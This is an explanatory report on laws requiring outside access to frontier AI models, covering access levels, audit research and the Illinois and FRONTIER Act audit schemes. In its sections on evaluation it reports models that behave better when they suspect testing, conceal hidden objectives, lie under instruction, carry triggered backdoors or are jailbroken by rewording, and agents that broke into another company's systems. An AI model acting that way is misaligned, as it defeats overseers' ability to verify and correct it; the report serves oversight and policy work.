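# Laws that require researcher access to frontier AI models, and whether they should expire or be reviewed

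## What researcher access means and why it became a legal question

Researcher access is the ability of people outside an AI company to study its models by querying them, measuring what they can do and, under some arrangements, examining their internal workings. Developers of the most capable models have mostly decided for themselves how much access to give. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to require some access by law. Drafters of these laws must decide who gets access, what companies must provide, and whether the requirement ends on a fixed date or remains in force until repealed.

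### Frontier models, weights and APIs

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so most laws count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, lists the thresholds. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, and the European AI Office can add smaller models by name. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and cover only developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or more. Training operations are a proxy for capability, so a small, efficient model with dangerous abilities could fall below either threshold. Of these three jurisdictions, only the EU has a quick way to cover such a model.

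Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the network turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable computers, alter it or share it. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the intermediate values that the network computes on its way to an answer change. These values are called activations, and they are the model's internal states. The model uses them to calculate a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then selects one. Users normally see only the selected tokens.

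Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers. Outsiders use the model through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the developer's servers and receive the answers. The API suits research better because a researcher can automate it and ask the same question ten thousand times with small changes. But the developer can log every request, limit how many a researcher can send, replace the model with a newer version or close the account.

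### Levels of access

The debate over researcher access uses a scale of access levels taken from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version that later work builds on.

A researcher with black-box access can only choose a model's inputs and see its outputs. That can be enough to test for discrimination. The researcher can send the model hundreds of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity, then compare its recommendations. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), published by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives unlawful discrimination as an example of a question that inputs and outputs alone may be enough to answer.

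Grey-box access adds some internal signals, often the token probabilities. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a black-box tester learns only that it refused. A grey-box tester can also see how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" instead, and can reword the request repeatedly, keeping the changes that raise that probability, until the model complies.

White-box access lets evaluators examine everything in the model itself, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would alter a given result), and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. For example, evaluators can look for an ability that safety training has suppressed but not removed by fine-tuning the model on a set of examples and checking whether the ability comes back.

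Casper and colleagues add two categories that matter to anyone drafting a law. Under "de facto white-box" access, the evaluator can run any procedure on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material about the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model scored well on an exam because the questions were in its training data needs to see that data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access. A statute that granted "white-box access" without defining it would leave the courts to decide whether it included them.

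The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document on how companies can comply with the AI Act, already has such a gap. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They propose three standard access levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. By their own reading, these levels match three phrases in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes). They treat time separately, since a tester with only a few days can hardly design new tests or rerun failed ones. Researchers dispute which level a given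 test needs, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) offers a way to measure how far extra data or computing power can substitute for deeper access.

### Research, evaluation, audit and government testing

People who argue about access often have different groups in mind. Academic researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers. Some of these questions, such as how abilities appear as models grow, may have little to do with the product. Others can repeat this work only if old versions of the model stay available.

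An evaluator measures what a particular model can do or how it behaves, often to check for a specific danger such as help with biological weapons. Much of this work happens before release, at the developer's invitation and under a promise of confidentiality. One evaluation method is red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

An auditor checks a developer against a standard, which may be a law or the developer's own safety framework (its written plan for finding and reducing severe risks). Some of this work requires no access to the model. For example, an auditor can use the company's records to check whether it ran the tests it promised. The term "audit" is used loosely. Casper and colleagues define it as a structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet specific criteria, which includes much of what others call evaluation.

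Government testing is evaluation by a public body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the UK's AI Security Institute. Public bodies use some of the same techniques as private evaluators, but they can also use classified information and run classified tests that no university could repeat. For example, a US executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

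For a lawmaker, the four activities involve three kinds of right-holder: auditors, public authorities and independent researchers. Auditors can have a right of access because the law requires developers to hire them, and public authorities can have one because of their official role. Independent researchers, who work for neither the company nor the state, can have one if some body vets them, or the law can at least protect them from enforcement of the company's terms of service. Evaluators fall under one of these three groups. A right for one group does little for the others. For example, a doctoral student who wants to study deception in language models gains almost nothing from a rule that the developer must hire an audit firm.

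### How access came to depend on voluntary programmes

For much of the field's history, researcher access was rarely a problem, because academics mostly studied models whose parameters, data and methods were public. OpenAI began to restrict access in 2019, when it at first released only the smaller versions of GPT-2. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and gave approved users access through an API, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it worried that people would use an open model to mass-produce disinformation.

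Shevlane (2022) named and defended this arrangement in *Structured Access*. He argues that a model's weights are both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Someone who publishes the weights hands over both and cannot take them back. Publishing a model but holding back one piece does not help much either. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that produces its text, because the output was often offensive. Users either could do nothing with it or found substitute code online. Access through a server lets people use a model without copying its weights, so the developer can set rules, watch for breaches and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

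All of this puts the developer in charge, an objection that Shevlane raised himself. In the same chapter that set out the idea of structured access, he suggested that governments could regulate the arrangement. For example, they could require developers to give outside researchers some minimum of access for interpretability tests, which study how a model works inside. The researcher would upload an analysis tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results.

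Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined how closed release had affected research. They coded 66 safety papers from 2020 onwards and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers by industry researchers, 26 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation. One of the 18 academic papers did so, and ten relied on open-source models. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, so the sample leans towards industry and its totals do not represent the whole field well, but the difference between the two groups is large.

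Seven of the 12 researchers interviewed, all mainly at universities, said access significantly affected which projects went ahead. Open models were a weak substitute at the time, since some abilities appeared only in the largest closed ones. Eight complained of missing information, and Bucknall and Trager cite a case where this undid a finding. A researcher had attributed a model's behaviour to a training method that uses people's ratings, and learned after publication that the developer had not used the method on that model. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" with stable versions, token probabilities, fine-tuning and fuller documentation, at least for trusted researchers. They addressed the proposal to companies rather than legislators.

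In July 2023 seven developers made voluntary commitments to the White House that included security testing by outside experts before release, and later that year five of them agreed to let the UK's new institute test their models. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released new models without giving the institute access first, although Google and Anthropic later allowed some tests. The developers reportedly feared setting a precedent for other countries. They also wanted to know, reasonably it seems, how the institute would test and how long it would take.

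Harrington and Vermeulen mapped the programmes of six developers and found that the companies acted as gatekeepers and could favour projects that matched their own priorities or posed little commercial threat. The leading developers did not open their training data, and none of the six shared information about how people used its models. British and American policy documents recommended outside access without requiring it. The EU AI Act obliged developers to test their riskiest models but did not specify minimum conditions for outside scrutiny. Seven of the study's eight recommendations were for industry. The eighth was for policymakers to create a programme in which an independent intermediary, rather than the company, handles researchers' access.

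Access has improved unevenly since then. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that some evaluators could now see a model's written reasoning and had more time, but that many still had black-box access and days rather than weeks. The UK institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The law in December 2026

No law gives outsiders a general right of access to frontier models, but several impose partial duties. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California and New York, according to CSIS, only require developers to disclose whether they used it. The EU AI Act accepts a developer's own testing, but companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to outside evaluation, unless the model resembles one already known to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. At the US federal level, CAISI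 tests models under agreements with five developers, and the June order sets up a framework for up to 30 days of government access before a model goes to other trusted partners. Both are formally voluntary, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as a licensing regime in effect. Companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Members of Congress have proposed three broader measures, none of which is law. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely on independent verification organisations, a type of outside auditor, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The closest that independent researchers have to a right of access is Article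 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which opens data from very large online platforms and might cover an AI model that such a platform builds into its service.

### Expiry clauses and review clauses

An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a law or part of one on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have overridden for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, unless Congress renewed the provision. If Congress had then done nothing, the states would have regained their power over the subject. A review clause requires some body to assess a law at set times, but the law stays in force unless the legislature changes it. Under California's S.B. 53, for example, the state's Department of Technology must consider each year from 2027 whether definitions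 such as "frontier model" need updating.

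## How much access an evaluation needs

A law that requires access has to specify what the developer must open to evaluators. Developers resist opening model internals, which can reveal trade secrets and private data, so a drafter needs to know how much each additional level of access helps an evaluator. Researchers were arguing for deeper access by 2024 but have only recently begun to measure its benefits, which vary a great deal with the question the evaluator wants to answer.

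### The case against black-box testing

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can audit a model rigorously through its inputs and outputs alone. A language model accepts more possible prompts than anyone could send, so a black-box tester sees only a small sample, and the result depends on which prompts the tester thought of. Some faults are also hard to find this way. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. A tester who does not know the phrase could send a million ordinary prompts and find nothing. Charnock and colleagues, who build on this work, report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). A tester with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, can also alter its activations directly and observe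 how its behaviour changes.

A contest that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in 2025 gives this argument some experimental support. Teams of auditors tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team with only API access did not (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). The losing team lacked both the weights and the data, though Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, describe it as the one without the data. The contest therefore does not show which of the two made the difference, and this matters to drafters because a statute would list them separately.

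### Measuring access, queries and computing power together

Goyal, Cen and Ho set out in November 2026 to separate such factors. They treat an auditor as having three resources: queries, computing power and access to the model's internals. Earlier studies had mostly varied one of these at a time.

They use a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples, as a stand-in for an auditor. They choose a question and a score for how well the probe answers it, then train a probe at every point on a grid of resource levels. For example, one probe sees only a model's answers to ten queries, while another also sees the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Higher levels of access add more of these layers, starting with those nearest the output. They measure computing power by the probe's size, counted in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).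 They ran each combination 64 times with different data and starting points, for a total of 71,680 runs for the task on language models alone.

The first task is a discrimination audit. The fairness gap of a yes-or-no classifier is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some towards large gaps and others towards small ones. The probe then used between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap. With moderately large probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, and enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits NTIA's view that inputs and outputs alone may be enough to detect discrimination, since the gap is a property of the model's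 outputs.

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For 1,500 small classifiers, Goyal, Cen and Ho chose a substitute input that got the opposite answer with similar confidence and otherwise resembled the original as closely as possible. They scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

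A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per model. Access to the classifier's raw score, which shows how confident it was, added 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05. More queries helped until about 100 per model. The access this task needs also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a side experiment where the substitutes did not match the original's confidence, the probe caught nearly all of them from the raw score alone.

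The third task uses four real language models, Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, with sizes given in billions of parameters. Each model classified simple statements as true or false, such as the statement that Bishkek is the name of a city. Sometimes its instructions told it to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had this instruction and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction, and it was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

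Here, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 for probes without access to hidden layers and 0.06 for probes with it. From the reply text alone, a probe with plenty of transcripts scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access could improve the score much more on Mistral.

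### An exchange rate between resources

Goyal, Cen and Ho draw level curves through the combinations of resources that give equal audit quality. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another, and the slope shows how much more is needed.

For Mistral, an auditor with access to one hidden layer reaches a mean AUROC of 0.849 with 100 transcripts. An auditor who sees only the replies and a summary of their token probabilities needs about ten times as many transcripts to do about as well, scoring 0.856 with 1,000. The gap is wider at higher scores. To reach 0.88, an auditor needs 180 transcripts with the hidden layer or 3,000 without it, which is about 17 times as many. Goyal, Cen and Ho do not calculate these ratios, but the ratios follow from the mean scores they publish for their largest probe.

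The same scores show how badly the rate travels from one model to another:

| Model | AUROC with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts, replies and token probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Llama 70B | 0.936 | 0.915 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.983 | 0.884 |

Giving an auditor thirty times as many transcripts more than makes up for withholding the hidden layer's activations on Mistral, and just about makes up for it on Gemma. It falls short on Llama and far short on Qwen. A developer that wants to keep its activations private could offer an auditor more queries instead, and for some models that would be a fair trade. But somebody has to test a model with full access to find out whether it is one of them.

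More access did not always help. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested their lie detectors on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows an answer because the user has announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones, so an auditor who tested the detector only on familiar lies would greatly overestimate it. When Llama lied by picking a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the probe with full access scored 0.49, no better than guessing, while a probe with only the text and token probabilities scored 0.57. A plausible reason is that hidden layers carry enough detail for the full-access probe to learn the quirks of its training examples.

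Goyal, Cen and Ho offer their method as a template and acknowledge that their curves do not represent all audits. Two of the three tasks use tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third covers one question about open models, using benchmark transcripts. The access scale stops at activations and leaves out fine-tuning, weights and training data, so the results cannot show what decided the contest over the hidden objective. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the weak effect of computing power on lie detection does not mean that an evaluator could fine-tune such a model, or run it as an agent for days, with little computing power. The probes also learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. A better probe might score higher with the same access, though, so the scores are a minimum.

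### Access levels for dangerous-capability tests

Charnock and colleagues start from the access evaluators receive in practice. The table shows what an evaluator would get at each of their three levels, AL1 to AL3, including how much time.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; a version without refusal training; written reasoning; the option to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; token probabilities; control over how the model picks tokens; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective; full access to the filters |
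| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); risky topics in the training data; brief statements about internal tests; a list of safeguards | Tool settings; a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
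| Possible use | Minor update, or a model that poses low risk | Large jump in capability | Major jump where the release decision depends on the result |

Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a paying customer gets. If the public version of a model refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, evaluators learn little about whether it could. They can find out by testing a version without refusal training. Charnock and colleagues also warn that the limits on customers' requests may leave evaluators with too few results to be statistically meaningful.

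Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and only the more flexible kind as white-box. Charnock and colleagues also include some activations in their general description of grey-box access but omit them from their list for AL2. A statute would have to define "grey-box access" as carefully as "white-box access".

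A developer can give an evaluator as little as a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Full reports of the developer's own tests would let an outsider see whether a model did badly because it lacked an ability or because the testers did not try hard enough. Such reports could also contain details about pathogens or weak safeguards, so Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting the reports or restricting them to evaluators with strong security.

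A longer evaluation takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator tests something different from what the public gets. Too little time is the more common complaint, however. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, METR carried out the only outside investigation in August 2026. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report.

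Charnock and colleagues based the levels on a survey of public evaluation reports and earlier research and on conversations with experts, not on experiments, and they expect the levels to need updating. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. As of January 2026, they knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so they base their expectations of AL3's benefits mostly on work with open models.

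Charnock and colleagues also conclude that model access, information and time "do not appear to be substitutable". This conflicts less than it seems to with the exchange rates that Goyal, Cen and Ho found, because Charnock and colleagues have in mind faults such as backdoors, which an evaluator may miss from outside even with the full training data. The manipulation task supports their view, since no number of yes-or-no answers made up for missing internals. They also accept that some substitution is possible. Token probabilities, for example, let an evaluator reach a statistically sound result with fewer samples, which helps when time is short. More data can often give an auditor more precision, but no number of queries will reveal a signal that never reaches the output.

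### Claims that testing cannot settle

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which weakens black-box results. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the evaluation institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's model o3. When researchers removed passages from the model's written reasoning in which it speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody can run this experiment through an ordinary API, because it requires changing the reasoning partway through.

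Reading a model's reasoning is not enough either. Anthropic examined the internal states of its model Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% in what it wrote. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, access to written reasoning, activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for the tools some developers use to suppress a model's awareness of tests. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from these rules, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the o3 figures.

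Seth and Sankarapu go further by imagining two models, one with no hidden objective and one that suppresses its hidden objective during every evaluation. Both leave the same record of behaviour, so an evaluator cannot tell from it which model they have. Better prompts and longer tests do not help while the concealment holds. Behavioural tests can still show that a model has a dangerous ability or measure its bias, but they cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu think governments have begun to expect that kind of assurance.

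One reply is that real models don't conceal their objectives perfectly. For example, o3 misbehaved even when it suspected it was being tested. Behavioural evidence can therefore at least change our estimate of how likely a hidden objective is. That is a reasonable basis for many decisions, though it isn't verification.

Access to internals does not yet close the gap either. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probes of Goyal, Cen and Ho looked just as good until they were tested on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Seth and Sankarapu say that the study of models' internal workings is not mature enough to support such claims on its own, and they propose pilots within existing voluntary arrangements before any mandate.

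Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that evaluations produce useful results, now that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. An evaluator with access to a company's offices and all its log files can still run a test that has little to do with the danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows when evaluators move from a single model to a whole system or several agents, because each step adds new sources of variation.

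Part of the remedy is to make evaluators state what their results support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking exactly what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the test to the claim. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks much the same questions of safety evaluations, which she treats as scientific experiments. A law could require every evaluation report to answer these questions, with little risk to trade secrets.

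### What a drafter can specify

An evaluator's access should depend on the claim the evaluation has to support, because a single level for everyone would give some evaluators too little and others more than they can use. A discrimination audit mainly needs many queries and the means to analyse them. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons needs versions of the model without safeguards, the ability to fine-tune them, and several weeks. An investigation of deception needs access to the model's activations and the ability to edit its reasoning, and its report should still not certify that deception is absent.

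A law can define the required access by its purpose. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording still applies when methods change, but it leaves the developer and the evaluator to argue over what is sufficient, usually a few weeks before a release. A list of required items prevents that argument but goes out of date. A drafter can use both, making the purpose the general rule and the list a minimum that a regulator may extend.

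Apollo Research proposes another rule that could adapt as the technology changes. Outside evaluators would get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer showed that the evaluators did not need it. But a developer that never examined its model's internals would not have to let outsiders examine them, and a developer that wanted to keep outsiders out would have a reason to test less. The rule therefore also needs a fixed minimum level of access.

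Goyal, Cen and Ho recommend that rules set out access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. A statute would therefore set a minimum number of queries, exempt evaluators from the limits on ordinary customers, and specify who pays for the computing. Charnock and colleagues' work adds working days and documents, including the system prompt and the developer's own test results. The count of days should start when the evaluator receives a version close to the one the developer will release. If the law also lets a developer offer more queries in place of internal access, the developer should have to show that the extra queries are an adequate substitute for the model in question, since an offer that would be enough for an auditor of Mistral would fall far short for an auditor of Qwen.

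## Auditors whom developers must hire and admit

American lawmakers have mostly chosen auditors as the outsiders who receive access, requiring the developer to hire an outside firm and let it in. Governments have long supervised company accounts this way, and it spares them the cost of building their own testing teams. The White House accord is a voluntary version of this duty, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A statute can give the auditor a right of entry and punish a developer that refuses. How much the auditor gets to see depends on a few words, which lawmakers have changed from one text to the next.

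### The Illinois compliance audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers developers above the same training and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws. From January 1, 2028, each must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check its compliance.

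The developer must follow its framework, which has to cover ten topics, including how the developer recognises a dangerous capability and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the models it uses internally. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

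Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, an outside laboratory will test whether the new model can help someone make nerve agents. The auditor looks for the contract, the dates and the results, and reports a deviation if the developer skipped a test. The auditor does not have to repeat the test or judge whether one test was enough. The act also sets no minimum standard for the promises, so a developer that promises less will find the audit easier to pass. The main restraint is publicity, because anyone can read the framework, and the developer must, within 30 days, publish a justification for any material change to it.

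Illinois therefore requires developers to undergo an outside audit, but only to describe any outside testing of their models. A developer's framework must explain how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, and its reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators took part. The act sets no minimum, so a developer could presumably report that none did.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. "Materials" is an odd word for a working model, and the only example in the text is documents. An auditor checking compliance will also have trouble showing that it needs to query a model, let alone examine its activations. It would have a better case if the framework makes a claim that it can check only by testing the model, such as that a filter blocks certain requests.

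The developer may impose security protocols on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. The act does not expressly require these restrictions to be reasonable. A court would probably infer some limit, because an auditor who could record nothing could hardly write the detailed report that the act requires.

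In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor, and the state does not license auditors. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in a few specialists. The act also bars financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and any payment that depends on the audit's result.

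Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. A developer could afford to pay the penalty instead of opening its files, though it would have to explain the missing audit to its customers and the state.

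### A similar audit in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a U.S. House bill, includes an audit requirement with much the same wording. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with four co-sponsors. Section 4(c) would require every large developer, as measured by revenue and AI spending, to hire an auditor within a year of enactment and every year after that. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework.

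The bill would close one gap in the Illinois scheme, which lets a developer make its audit easy by promising very little in its framework. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year.

It also widens the auditor's access, which would have to be "timely" and cover materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit. Illinois doesn't require timely access, so a developer there could hand over its files a week before the report is due and argue that it had complied. Access to personnel matters because an engineer may remember a worrying test that nobody wrote up. The word "systems" gives an auditor a stronger argument for using the model itself, since a model running on a company's servers is a system in the ordinary sense.

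A developer could still dispute that reading. Section 9, which describes the state rules the bill would displace, mentions duties to provide access to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code" and evaluation results. The access clause in section 4(c) refers to these only in general words. Lawyers often argue that when legislators name something in one section and omit it from another, the omission is deliberate. The words "all other information reasonably necessary" are a good answer to that, but a developer could spend months pressing the argument. Naming the model in the access clause would prevent the dispute.

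### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

Section 5 would also require each of the very largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by the Under Secretary. This verifier would assess whether the developer's promises, and everything else it does about catastrophic risk, are good enough, whereas a compliance auditor checks whether the promises were kept. The verifier's work would cover models that the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.

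The FRONTIER Act treats a developer's precautions as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, because the bill does not explain how to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a one-in-a-million chance that the same model helps someone start a pandemic. Their conclusions would depend heavily on the methods the Under Secretary approves.

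To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and other methods, how it would prescribe corrections and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if it seriously departed from the plan or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored.

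Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, argues that fixed testing rules cannot keep pace with AI. The bill instead sets one standard, lets competing verifiers improve their methods and allows the government to remove those whose work fails. That is an advantage over a statute that lists specific tests. But a regulator may learn that a verifier's work was poor only after an accident, and catastrophes are too rare to provide much of a track record. The bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The government would therefore have to rely mainly on the threat of revoking licences to keep verifiers careful.

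A very large developer would have to hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing an organisation with the capacity to take on the work. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, so even with no delay, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers.

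The verifier's right of access resembles the auditor's, but two additions make it harder for a developer to obstruct. The developer's security protocols would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. At OpenAI, METR could not query the main model. Under section 5, a verifier in that position could ask for access to the model as a system it reasonably needed, and would have to report a refusal.

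The bill does not expressly require a verifier to test a model, however. Whether a verifier runs tests would depend on its licensed plan and on the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments. The drafters presumably expected some testing, since the first thing an applicant must describe is its benchmarks and other methods. But a verifier could, in principle, do much of its work by reviewing tests that the developer ran.

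### Deadlines, penalties and unresolved problems

A verifier would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad one. The FRONTIER Act then sets a tight timetable:

| Days after the developer receives the report | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| By day 14 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended corrections |
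| Within 7 days of that reply | The verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| By day 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary with a redacted copy of the report |

If a verifier decided between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for example because users had found a way round a safeguard, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The developer would then have seven days to reply, and the verifier would have seven more to judge the reply. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

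Developers that broke these rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Denying access is a violation, so a developer that shut out its verifier for 30 days could owe $30 million, a little under 2% of the average yearly revenue of the smallest company in this group. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could also ask a court for an injunction, which may worry a developer more than the penalties.

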